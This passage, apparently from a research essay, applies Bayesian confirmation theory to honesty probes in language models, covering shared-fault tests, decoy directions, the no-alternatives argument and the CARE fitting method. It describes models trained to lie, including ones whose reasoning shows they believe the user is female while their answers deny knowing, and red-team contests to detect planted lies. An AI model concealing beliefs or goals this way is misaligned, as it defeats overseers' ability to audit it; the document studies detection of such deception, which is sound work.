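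Suppose each test has a 0.9 chance of passing if the hypothesis is true and a 0.3 chance if it is false. If the results are independent in both cases, two passes have a Bayes factor of 0.81 / 0.09, or 9. If the tests always agree when the hypothesis is true but are independent when it is false, the factor rises slightly, to 0.9 / 0.09, or 10. If they are independent when the hypothesis is true but always agree when it is false, the factor falls to 0.81 / 0.3, or 2.7, which is less than the factor of 3 for a single pass.

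How much confidence a second test adds depends on how much more likely a true hypothesis is to pass it than a false one, given that both passed the first. Correlation between the tests can raise the true hypothesis's chance only a little, because it was already likely to pass. It can raise the false hypothesis's chance much more, since whatever let it pass the first test may let it pass the second. A researcher judging whether two tests are independent should therefore suppose that the direction does not carry honesty but passed the first test anyway, and ask how surprising a second pass would be.

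### A model of unreliable tests

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, work out what happens when a scientist tests a hypothesis with instruments that may not work. Their model separates the hypothesis from its testable consequences. One consequence of the honesty hypothesis might be that the direction separates lies from sincere answers about medicine. The test checks this consequence, but it may be faulty. Four numbers describe the situation:

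- ***p*** is the chance that the consequence holds if the hypothesis is true.
- ***q*** is the chance that it holds if the hypothesis is false.
- ***r*** is the chance that the test is sound, meaning that it passes exactly when the consequence holds.
- ***a*** is the chance that an unsound test passes anyway.

These letters are unrelated to the rivals' priors and the covariance vectors in earlier formulas. A test can pass because it is sound and the consequence holds, or because it is unsound and passes anyway. The probability of a pass is therefore *pr* + *a*(1 − *r*) if the hypothesis is true and *qr* + *a*(1 − *r*) if it is false.

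Take *p* = 0.95, *q* = 0.1, *r* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.8, with a prior of 0.3 for the honesty hypothesis. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for honesty tests. A high value of *a* is reasonable, though, because a confound in the texts tends to make a test pass. With these numbers:

- If the hypothesis is true, the test passes with probability 0.665 + 0.24 = 0.905.
- If it is false, the test passes with probability 0.07 + 0.24 = 0.31.

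Passing one test has a Bayes factor of 0.905 / 0.31, or 2.92, and raises the probability of honesty from 0.3 to 0.56. If the test were certain to be sound, the factor would be 0.95 / 0.1, or 9.5. Passing three fully independent tests has a combined factor of 2.92 cubed, or 24.9, and raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.91.

How much confidence tests with a shared fault can add depends on how an unsound test behaves. Bovens and Hartmann treat it as a randomizer, which passes with probability *a* each time regardless of the facts. If *a* is 0.8 and a researcher checks the same consequence three times with one instrument, a randomizer will pass all three times with probability 0.8³, or only 0.51, so a run of passes is evidence that the instrument is sound. The Bayes factor rises from 2.92 after one pass to 3.27 after two and 3.66 after three, and would approach 9.5 after many repetitions.

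*The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (Claveau, 2013) replaces this random error with systematic error. An unsound instrument now either always passes, with probability *a*, or always fails. The calculation for one test doesn't change. But once an unsound instrument has passed, further passes on the same consequence are certain and add nothing, so three passes have the same Bayes factor as one, 2.92.

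Random error reasonably describes some problems in interpretability. Bajwa and Poesio's judge scored only 24 answers at each steering strength, so a fresh sample might have given a different average. Claveau's version seems to fit confounds better, because repeating a test doesn't remove a confound from the texts it uses.

### Three passes with one fault

Tests can share a fault, a consequence, both or neither. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, give formulas for two tests in each of these cases, assuming systematic error, and the same reasoning extends to three:

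| What the tests share | One pass | Two passes | Three passes | Probability of honesty after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.92 | 8.52 | 24.9 | 0.91 |
| The consequence only | 2.92 | 6.01 | 8.27 | 0.78 |
| The fault only | 2.92 | 3.53 | 3.49 | 0.60 |
| Both | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 0.56 |

Sharing both is the situation of a researcher who runs a transfer test and an erasure test under conditions where, as shown earlier, one result can be calculated from the other. Sharing only the fault is probably more common. For example, a researcher might check transfer to new topics, survival of role play after erasure, and steering, all with the same contrast texts and labels. For *n* such tests that all pass, the Bayes factor is:

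(*p*ⁿ*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)) / (*q*ⁿ*r* + *a*(1 − *r*))

The second test helps because a false hypothesis is unlikely to have two true consequences. Squaring *q* reduces it from 0.1 to 0.01, so *q*²*r* is only 0.007, and further tests can reduce it more. But the other term in the denominator, *a*(1 − *r*), remains 0.24 however many tests the researcher adds. This is the probability that the shared set-up has a fault that makes everything pass.

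The Bayes factor therefore could not exceed (0.7 + 0.24) / 0.24, or 3.92, even if *p* were 1, meaning that a true hypothesis never failed a sound test. With a prior of 0.3, the probability of honesty could not exceed 0.63.

The factor falls slightly, from 3.53 after two passes to 3.49 after three, because *p* is less than 1. If the hypothesis is false, the probability that the shared fault is responsible for the first two passes is 0.97, and a third pass has a probability of 0.974. If the hypothesis is true, the tests are probably sound, but a sound test has a 5% chance of failing, so a third pass has a probability of only 0.964. A third pass is therefore slightly more likely if the hypothesis is false, which lowers the factor. The factor keeps falling with each further pass, and after nine it is 2.84, lower than after one.

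Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a much steeper fall in a model of police line-ups. In the experiments they drew on, witnesses picked a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, and that in these each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. On these figures it is about 94% after three witnesses and 59% after ten. Even if the suspect is guilty, ten witnesses are very unlikely to all pick him in a fair line-up, because each has a 48% chance of missing him. The probability of honesty in the worked example falls more slowly because a sound honesty test passes 95% of the time when the hypothesis is true.

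Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in ancient Jewish law that acquitted a defendant if the judges unanimously condemned him. Similarly, in the honesty example, two passes and a failure support the hypothesis more than three passes do. A mixed result rules out both a fault that makes every test pass and one that makes every test fail, so the set-up must be sound. The Bayes factor is then (0.95² × 0.05) / (0.1² × 0.9), or 5.01, and the probability of honesty is 0.68.

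This result depends on assuming that a shared fault makes every test pass. Real confounds are less consistent, so a failure is not good news in itself. But the example shows why it is useful to know that a battery of tests can produce a failure.

The ceiling depends heavily on how likely the shared set-up is to be sound. With *p* = 1 and *q*ⁿ close to zero, it is 1 + *r* / (*a*(1 − *r*)):

| Chance that the shared set-up is sound (*r*) | Ceiling if *a* = 0.5 | Ceiling if *a* = 0.8 |
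|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 19.0 | 12.3 |
| 0.95 | 39.0 | 24.8 |

To raise the probability of honesty from 0.3 to 0.9, a researcher needs a Bayes factor of 21. If *a* is 0.8, tests that share a set-up can provide this only if she is at least 94% confident that the set-up is sound. Researchers have often found confounds in earlier honesty tests, so 94% seems too high for a set-up that nobody outside the original team has examined.

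### Where varied evidence confirms less

The table of shared faults and consequences seems to support the variety-of-evidence thesis, a popular principle that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Some philosophers thought they could prove this in general, but Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions.

There is an exception when the same consequence is checked twice and unsound instruments are randomizers. Two passes from one instrument can then support the hypothesis more than one pass from each of two independent instruments. This happens when (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is greater than one half, so both *a* and *r* must be low. Instruments are then usually unsound, and unsound ones seldom pass, so a second pass from the same instrument is good evidence that it is sound. In the honesty example the product is 0.06, so independent tests are better. The exception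 will rarely matter for honesty tests if confounds make them easy to pass.

Claveau's change to systematic error removes the exception. Claveau and Grenier proved that under systematic error, two tests with separate faults always support the hypothesis more than two tests that share a fault, if nothing else differs. But they also found that checking a different consequence of the hypothesis sometimes supports it less than checking the same one again.

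In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts at a probability of 0.5 and the source has a 75% chance of being reliable. An unreliable source has a 33% chance of being biased towards a positive report. Each consequence has a 33% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. A first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.79, and repeating the check on the same consequence leaves it there. But if the same source also reports that a different consequence holds, the probability drops to 0.67. Two such consequences are unlikely to hold together even if the hypothesis is true, so bias becomes the better explanation. The probability that the source is biased towards positive reports rises from 0.08 to 0.39 after the report on the first consequence and to 0.67 after the report on the second.

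A battery of honesty tests could have this problem if some of the tests were very hard. Suppose that even a genuine honesty direction would usually fail to transfer from trivia questions to reports about computer code. If a direction passes that test and several equally hard ones, all run through one doubtful pipeline, a fault in the pipeline becomes more likely. The same passes would be stronger evidence for the direction if they came from separate pipelines.

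Claveau and Grenier calculated the share of the space of possible parameter values that produces such reversals. When they compared two tests of different consequences with two tests of the same consequence, the share was 28% with a shared fault and 18% with separate faults. These shares aren't probabilities, because real tests may not be spread evenly over the space. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis fails as a universal law but still works as a rule of thumb.

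Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, use a less extreme picture of reliability. Their reliable instruments sometimes make random errors, and their biased ones tend to give positive reports but don't always do so. The thesis still fails in this model, but for a considerably smaller range of parameter values, and it holds in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased. The thesis holds, and independent instruments are better, as long as the ratio of false positives to true positives is lower for reliable instruments than for biased ones, as one would normally expect.

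### Degrees of independence

The tests discussed so far either share a fault completely or not at all. Real tests usually fall in between. For example, two teams might use different texts and models but the same judge. Claveau proposed a measure of independence that runs from 0 for a fully shared fault to 1 for fully separate ones, and found that small increases in independence sometimes reduced the support for a hypothesis. Claveau and Grenier found many more such cases when the tests checked different consequences of the hypothesis.

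Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that the measure itself is flawed. Claveau raises certain probabilities to a power that grows with independence, and calculates the others so that everything adds up. For some inputs, this produces negative probabilities. In one of Landes's examples, the probability that one source is reliable while the other is biased towards positive reports is −0.03%. If reliability is a simple yes or no, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model, the corresponding requirements contradict one another. Dropping one of them avoids the contradiction, but then changing the independence also changes how reliable each source is, so other things are no longer equal.

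Landes instead proposes a linear measure, in effect a weighted average of the fully shared and fully separate cases. It gives no negative probabilities. It also adds no reversals, because support for the hypothesis moves steadily in one direction between the two extremes. The reversals in Claveau and Grenier's comparison of same and different consequences remain, since they don't depend on a measure of partial independence.

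The linear measure makes it easy to estimate the cost of a partly shared set-up. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that three tests of different consequences have separate sources of error and a 10% chance that they have a single shared one. With the earlier inputs, the three passes have these probabilities:

- If the hypothesis is true: 0.9 × 0.741 + 0.1 × 0.840 = 0.751.
- If it is false: 0.9 × 0.0298 + 0.1 × 0.2407 = 0.0509.

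The Bayes factor is 14.8, down from 24.9 for fully independent tests. It falls to 5.8 if the chance of a shared source of error is 50%. Even a modest suspicion that the tests share a source of error removes a large part of their combined support. This is because three passes are very unlikely if the hypothesis is false and the faults are separate, so even a small chance of a shared fault accounts for much of the probability of getting three passes when the hypothesis is false.

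### Diversity as ruling out a rival

All these models describe variety as some form of independence. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks this misses how scientists use varied evidence. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water and suspected that the unusual shape of that species' grains caused the motion. He tried the pollen of other plants, and it moved too. To find out whether the motion came from something alive in the pollen, he tried inorganic powders, including one from a fragment of the Sphinx, and they also moved. Later physicists varied the liquid, the container and the lighting.

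These experiments were far from independent. They shared most of their equipment and procedures, and each result made the next more predictable. If the motion had come from a vital force in pollen, for example, seeing it in one species would have given much more reason to expect it in another. Schupbach points out that this is dependence given that the molecular explanation is false, which is the kind that weakens the evidence from a series of passed tests. Yet together the experiments strongly supported the molecular explanation.

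On Schupbach's account, a new test adds diversity if it can distinguish the favoured hypothesis from a rival that the earlier tests did not rule out. We must expect the test to pass if the favoured hypothesis is true and to fail if the rival is true. The test may resemble the earlier ones in every other respect. In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach traces this approach to the philosopher Paul Horwich's account of diverse evidence.

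This explains why the earlier test with round and square brackets was so informative, even though it hardly changed the text. Suppose that after some tests, a researcher gives honesty a probability of 0.5, obedience 0.2 and the catch-all 0.3. A pass on a new topic leaves these probabilities unchanged if all three hypotheses predict it equally well. A pass on the bracket test eliminates obedience, which raises the probability of honesty to 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63, if the catch-all predicts that pass as well as honesty does. Schupbach's formula also contains a catch-all term, and he shows that eliminating a mutually exclusive rival supports the favoured hypothesis. The gain depends on how probable the rival had been.

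Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts that the account fits Brownian motion but argues that it often fails for scientific models such as epidemic simulations. When simulations agree, they agree about what happens in the simulations, and a claim about a real epidemic explains that agreement only if the simulations are also adequate. The objection has less force against tests on a language model, because the model is the thing under study. But Harris's point about explanation still applies. A person's weight explains the reading on a scale only if the scale also works. Similarly, the honesty hypothesis explains a high AUROC only if the texts and labels are also sound.

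On Schupbach's account, a shared fault is therefore one of the rival explanations we need to rule out. In the worked example, it is why the denominator could not fall below 0.24. Passing another test with the same labels would not rule out this explanation, but passing one with independently made labels could count against it. Both approaches lead to this conclusion, though one treats the problem as dependence between tests and the other as a rival explanation that has not been ruled out.

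They differ more when the rival is unknown. Schupbach's account compares the favoured hypothesis with competitors that researchers have in mind, and he says that strong differences between tests do not matter apart from those hypotheses. If nobody has formulated a rival, nobody can work out which test it would fail, so the account gives no reason to prefer one test to another or to think that a set of tests is diverse enough. It can only be applied later, when somebody names the rival and checks it against the results.

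Varying the tests broadly is still useful in that situation, because a change to the texts, labels or way of eliciting lies may happen to yield evidence against a rival explanation no one has thought of. Brown's experiments with inorganic powders would have counted against any explanation that required living matter, including ones he had never considered. But researchers tend to vary the things they already suspect might matter, so this guards against some unknown rivals better than others.

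Using independent teams and equipment doesn't solve the problem either. In the table of shared faults, *q* = 0.1 meant that each consequence had its own 10% chance of holding if the honesty hypothesis was false. Suppose instead that, if the hypothesis is false, the direction has a 10% chance of carrying one unlisted property that predicts every consequence and a 90% chance of carrying something that predicts none of them. Each test on its own has the same Bayes factor as before. But even with completely separate faults, three passes now give a combined Bayes factor of 7.8 instead of 24.9, and the probability of the honesty hypothesis is 0.77 instead of 0.91. The combined factor can't exceed 10, however many teams repeat the tests, unless one of them happens to run a test that a direction with the unlisted property would fail.

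## Ways to leave less room for unknown rivals

In the earlier formula, unlisted rivals contribute the term *c*L_c, where *c* is their combined prior probability and L_c is the probability of the results if one of them is true. A search that turns up no rivals can lower *c*. Running the battery on directions that do not carry honesty gives an estimate of L_c, and extracting the direction from deliberately varied data may reduce L_c. Researchers can also claim less about the direction, so that fewer hypotheses conflict with the claim.

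### When a search for rivals finds nothing

Dellsén's formula for a failed search needs a value for the search's sensitivity. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask what a failed search shows when nobody knows how hard the alternatives are to find. They were thinking of theories such as string theory, which physicists cannot yet test directly. Their argument has four variables:

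- **T:** the hypothesis is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations.
- **Y:** the number of alternatives that meet the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions.
- **F:** scientists have searched hard and found no alternative.
- **D:** the difficulty of the problem, which covers everything else that affects the search, including the scientists' skill and resources.

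They make five assumptions:

1. For anyone who already knows the number of alternatives, a failed search has no further bearing on whether the hypothesis is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. Having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes the hypothesis more likely to be adequate.
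5. For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the smaller number makes both a failed search and an adequate hypothesis strictly more likely.

From these they prove that F raises the probability of T. Write *y*_i for the probability that there are exactly *i* alternatives, *d*_j for the probability of difficulty level *j*, *t*_i for the probability of T given *i* alternatives, and *f*_ij for the probability of a failed search given both. Then, summing over all *i*, *j* and *k*:

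P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = ½ Σ *d*_j *y*_i *y*_k (*t*_i − *t*_k)(*f*_ij − *f*_kj)

The third and fourth assumptions imply that the two differences in brackets never have opposite signs, so no term is negative. The fifth assumption makes at least one term positive. The result holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as she is not certain.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that the honesty hypothesis has no rivals and an 80% chance that it has seven. If it has none, it is certainly right, and if it has seven, it has a one in eight chance of being right. Its prior probability is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/8, or 30%. A good search has a 20% chance of finding each rival, so it would miss all seven 21% of the time. A poor search has a 1% chance of finding each and would miss all seven 93% of the time. If she thinks her search is as likely to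 be poor as good, finding no rivals raises the probability of the honesty hypothesis from 30% to 39%.

Finding nothing also raises the probability that the search was poor from 0.50 to 0.72, a proportionally larger increase than the one for honesty. Dawid and colleagues themselves warn that a failed search may support the idea that the problem is too hard for current science more than it supports the hypothesis. The probability of honesty would be 0.60 if the researcher knew that her search was good, and 0.31 if she knew that it was poor.

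The second assumption is doubtful for neural networks. If a model uses many features with no human counterpart, there will be more rivals, and people will find them harder to think of. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general theorem that doesn't need this assumption, but the support may still shrink. If her search has a 75% chance of being poor when there are seven rivals, the probability of honesty in the example rises only to 0.34.

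In *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, van Basshuysen (2015) challenges the link between the number of alternatives and the truth of the hypothesis. Treating all the hypotheses as equally probable would produce this link, as in the example, but he objects that scientists hold a hypothesis because they have reasons to think it true, rather than choosing one at random. He concludes that the proof will persuade only people who already accept this kind of evidence.

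He adds a counterexample with ten equally probable hypotheses, five of which imply some background claim. Ruling out one of the five makes the background claim less probable, and he infers that the other four should become less probable too. But that inference counts the same evidence twice. Ordinary updating raises each of the nine remaining hypotheses from 1/10 to 1/9, and the fall in the background claim's probability, from 1/2 to 4/9, is already part of that update.

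Van Basshuysen's main objection is better, though it is less convincing for honesty directions. Researchers usually choose the honesty hypothesis because they want an honesty detector, often before looking at the model. If seven other properties would produce the same results, that choice gives little reason to favour honesty over them.

Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, points out that the theorem guarantees some support, but that this support might be negligible. The rise from 0.30 to 0.31 after a poor search is an example. Menon thinks only contrived priors would make the support significant. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger had sketched a reason for this. If similar theories in the same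 programme have repeatedly made correct predictions, that suggests the programme's problems have few alternative solutions.

Researchers can't yet use this reply to defend honesty probes, because later tests have often exposed rival interpretations. They therefore need direct evidence that their own search for rivals was good.

She could get it by planting confounds. Suppose she gives an outside team forty directions, twenty of which she has secretly fitted to properties such as obedience or the likelihood of the answer. If the team identifies eighteen of the twenty, the team's sensitivity to confounds of that sort is about 0.9. Safety researchers already run similar contests. Cooney describes some in which a red team builds test cases that contain lies, and a blue team tries to detect the lies without too many false alarms.

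The searchers should also look for failures before they have explanations. They could have a program generate thousands of varied texts and pick out those where the direction's score disagrees with the label. This partly avoids the bias towards confounds with everyday names, because a failure can count against a direction before anyone can name its cause. This happened with the "Did you lie?" probe. The search has to continue after the direction is in use, since finding nothing is informative only if people are really trying. Dawid (2020) similarly argues in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* that taking this kind of evidence seriously is a reason to pursue alternatives rather than suppress them.

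### Decoy directions

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar results from untrained neural networks.

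One experiment used BERT, a small language model. The researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict whether a film review was positive, and every probe beat random guessing by a wide margin. They then gave 100 copies of BERT random weights, trained probes on those, and calculated:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that did at least as well) / (number of random networks + 1)

Sentiment probes could not distinguish the trained BERT from the random networks at any layer, and part-of-speech probes could do so only in the middle layers. The words of a text carry a lot of information about its sentiment and grammar, and some of it remains after the text passes through random layers.

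The same control would be useful for honesty. A network with random weights has no beliefs, so if a probe on its activations separates honest from dishonest answers, it must be relying on differences in wording. An AUROC of 0.95 on the trained model would be much less impressive if random networks reached 0.90.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this correction "a low bar", and a role-play direction in a trained model would easily clear it. A researcher therefore needs several kinds of decoy, meaning directions that she knows do not carry honesty:

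| Decoy | What it would mean if the decoy passed |
|---|---|
| Random direction | almost any direction can pass |
| Direction fitted to shuffled labels | the fitting procedure finds patterns by chance |
| Direction from an untrained network | the wording separates the classes |
| Direction fitted to a named confound | the battery cannot tell honesty from that confound |

To make a role-play decoy, the researcher needs data in which role play and honesty vary separately. Otherwise she may fit the honesty direction again and call it role play. She then runs the decoy through the same tests as the real candidate, using the same texts, labels, layers and judge.

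The share of decoys that pass every test measures how far the tests depend on each other when the honesty hypothesis is false. Suppose she runs three tests on 100 confound decoys, and 30 pass each test. If the tests were independent, about three decoys would pass all of them, since 0.3³ is 0.027. Suppose 20 do. If a genuine honesty direction would pass all three with a probability of 0.73, the Bayes factor for three passes is 0.73 / 0.20, or about 3.6, compared with 27 if the tests were independent. Unlike the earlier reliability model, this estimate doesn't require her to guess how likely a shared fault is.

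The estimate is rough when there are few decoys. If none of 20 passes every test, the true pass rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, and the Bayes factor as low as 5.2. If none of 100 passes, the pass rate could be as high as 3% and the Bayes factor as low as 25. These limits hold only if the decoys are independent cases, so a hundred versions of one role-play direction would provide little more evidence than one.

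The overall pass rate also depends on the mix of decoys. If she added 900 random directions that all failed, it would drop from 20% to 2% and the apparent Bayes factor would rise to 36, even though confounds would pass as often as before. Pass rates are informative only if she reports them separately for each kind of decoy.

Researchers can build decoys only from rivals they have thought of, which probably makes the test battery look better than it is. They design tests to catch the confounds they know about, so decoys built from those confounds should fail more often than unknown rivals would. Suppose that 5% of the decoys pass every test, the listed rivals have been ruled out, and honesty and the catch-all for unlisted rivals each had a prior probability of 0.3. The probability of honesty is then 0.94 if all unlisted rivals behave like the decoys, but 0.65 if half of the catch-all's probability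 belongs to rivals that pass as often as honesty does.

To reduce this bias, a second team can choose the confounds without telling the people who design the tests. Researchers can also take an old battery of tests, build decoys from rival interpretations discovered since, and count how many would have passed. This estimates how well a battery rules out rivals its designers had not considered. For the early tests of honesty probes, a large share of the decoys would probably have passed, because the rivals discovered later mostly predicted the same successes.

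### Models whose beliefs are known

Decoys show how often a wrong direction passes a test, but to find out whether a direction responds to real lies, researchers need a model that they know believes one thing and states another. In an early attempt in 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt, then checked whether probes could still recover the right answers. They knew which answers were false because they had chosen the rule for the errors, but that did not tell them what the models believed.

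Cooney found the same gap in later work. A model that has learned to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may say it as a reflex. In seven families of openly available models that researchers had trained to hide something, Cooney found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

The 13 belief-verified models mentioned earlier were meant to fix this. Some of them learned to treat the user as a woman while denying that they knew the user's gender. One of these models chose the feminine verb form when a user asked it to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French. When the user asked whether it believed they were male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that the user was female but denied knowing in its answer. Cooney kept only answers whose reasoning showed the belief, and also tested the gender models on unfamiliar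 tasks where the belief was relevant. The models acted on the belief in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with the other.

The table compares three detectors on prompted lies and on these trained models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
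|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AUROCs suggest that the cut-off was part of the problem. The first probe still ranked most lies above honest answers, but the threshold Cooney had set on ordinary conversations no longer separated the two. Cooney also gave the original models the gender secret in a prompt instead of through training. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 there, while the other two detectors stayed near chance. Training therefore seems to have weakened the "Did you lie?" probe, while the other two already had trouble with this kind of secret.

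Models like these are useful because no prompt tells them to lie when researchers test them. A direction that only tracked an instruction to deceive should fail the test, so passing would be strong evidence that the direction tracks something else. But the models learned from answers that were originally produced with a prompt, and Cooney thinks they probably still resemble models prompted to lie in some ways.

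Verification is also circular, as Cooney acknowledges. Showing that a model secretly believes something means detecting a lie, so researchers can verify only models whose lies some method can detect. Here they used the models' reasoning. A model whose reasoning didn't reveal its belief would never enter the test set, and a probe might fail on just this kind of model.

### Directions that hold across varied data

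Confounds usually get into a direction when researchers fit it. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, try to keep them out by fitting on several "environments", such as different prompt styles, sources or topics. Their method, Context-Aided Representation Extraction (CARE), splits the direction for each environment into two parts. One part, *w*₀, is common to all environments. The other, *w*_z, belongs only to environment *z* and lies at right angles to *w*₀. For an activation *h*, the predicted probability that the concept is present is:

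σ(*w*₀·*h* + *w*_z·*h* + *b*)

Here *b* is a constant, both vectors have length one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training reduces the average prediction error across environments. A second term in the objective rewards *w*_z for predicting the label by itself, so that it stays informative. An optional third term penalizes *w*₀ if it works better in some environments than in others. After training, researchers can use *w*₀ alone, or add *w*_z when they know which environment a text comes from.

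Treating environments separately can cancel out a confound, much as balancing affirmative and negated sentences did in the earlier example. Suppose a certain tone goes with honesty in trivia but with dishonesty in reports about code. If most of the data are trivia, a direction fitted to the pooled data will partly track tone. Giving each environment equal weight lets the two effects cancel. Researchers would need to know only that trivia and code might differ, not that tone was the confound.

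Karlekar and colleagues tested CARE on grammatical number, refusal of harmful requests and toxicity, but not on honesty. In the grammar task, 95% of the singular subjects in the training data came in simple sentences, and 95% of the plural ones in sentences with a relative clause. The test data reversed this pattern. At one layer of GPT-2, the accuracy of ordinary logistic regression dropped from 93% on matching data to 19% on reversed data, while the accuracy of the shared CARE direction dropped from 99% to 85%. For toxicity, the shared direction was the best method on 11 of 15 tests with groups absent from training.

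It did not always work. On one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the shared refusal direction was more accurate than any other method on reversed data but still classified only 44.5% of prompts correctly, which is worse than guessing.

CARE can remove a confound that no one has named, as long as the confound's relation to honesty changes from one environment to another. Suppose such confounds account for 60% of the catch-all's probability, and CARE removes all of them. If only honesty and the catch-all remain, with 0.3 each, the probability of honesty becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.12), or about 0.71, instead of 0.5.

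The other 40%, which include the hardest cases, would survive. If a confound accompanies honesty in every environment, it ends up in *w*₀. Even the grammar experiment depended on the 5% of training examples that broke the pattern. Jayabahu's ally trials contained no such examples, so splitting them into environments would not have helped. His mixed fitting data and the forced answers in von Klinski and colleagues' newest probe worked because they added the missing cases. Researchers' choice of environments also depends on what they already suspect.

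Honesty may take different forms in different settings, so the environment-specific part, *w*_z, may carry some of it. Karlekar and colleagues measure how much *w*_z matters by swapping it with that of another environment and recording the loss in accuracy. In simulated data where they chose what each part carried, the loss was close to zero when only the shared part carried the concept, and large when the environments had conflicting directions. With real data, a large loss would show that *w*_z contains information about the labels in its own environment, but that information could be either a local form of honesty or a local confound.

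### Claiming only what the tests cover

Van Fraassen, who raised the bad-lot objection, also defends constructive empiricism, the view that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that what it implies about observable things is true. Someone could treat an honesty direction the same way, expecting its scores to separate honest from dishonest outputs but taking no position on whether the model represents honesty.

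This lets her ignore only the rivals that would never lead to a different score. Obedience, likelihood and role play all predict different scores from honesty on some outputs, which is how researchers discovered them. She still has to rule them out if she claims that the direction is adequate for every kind of dishonesty. To ignore them, she also has to restrict her claim to stated conditions.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give rules for stating interpretability claims. For example, they treat successful steering as evidence only that a vector is a "control handle" for the behaviour under the conditions tested. They classified 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed.

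They also ask researchers to report which hypotheses their evidence cannot distinguish. Their example is a pair of iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. The two look and weigh the same, but a magnet separates them. Similarly, if honesty and obedience always occur together in the test data, the researcher should report that the direction tracks one or the other. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) does this by acknowledging that its truth probes "may track coherence or likelihood" instead of belief.

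A restricted claim can have a firm statistical basis. Suppose a researcher draws 300 lies at random from the conditions she has specified, and a detector catches all of them. If the labels are right, she can be 95% confident that the detector misses fewer than 1% of lies under those conditions. She doesn't need a prior for the honesty hypothesis or a guess about the catch-all to reach this conclusion.

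That guarantee weakens quickly outside the sample. If 5% of the lies in actual use are of some other kind, the detector might miss all of them, which could raise its overall miss rate to about 6%. If half are of another kind, the rate could be just over 50%. A careful user would therefore check whether new texts still resemble the sample, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Checking the texts can still miss cases where the model lies for a new reason in a text that looks ordinary.

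Some researchers reply that interpretability should be judged by its success on practical tasks rather than by whether it has found the right explanation. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on one task supports a prediction about another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first and fail on the second. Anyone who relies on the detector in a new setting therefore still needs to look for rival explanations.

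How much this matters depends on what the detector is used for. Cooney distinguishes a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be useful alongside other auditing methods, from a "strong hope", that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. For the weak hope, a restricted claim may be enough. A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general can still help auditors decide where to look, and other methods can catch some of what it misses.

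The strong hope concerns statements such as "this model does not believe it has a certain harmful goal, with a probability of at least 95%". The most worrying case is a highly capable model that hides such a goal. Cooney notes that researchers have no real examples of one, so they cannot draw a random sample of 300 of its lies. Anyone who uses a direction to support the statement therefore relies on a view about what information the direction carries, and must again assign a value to *c*L_c.
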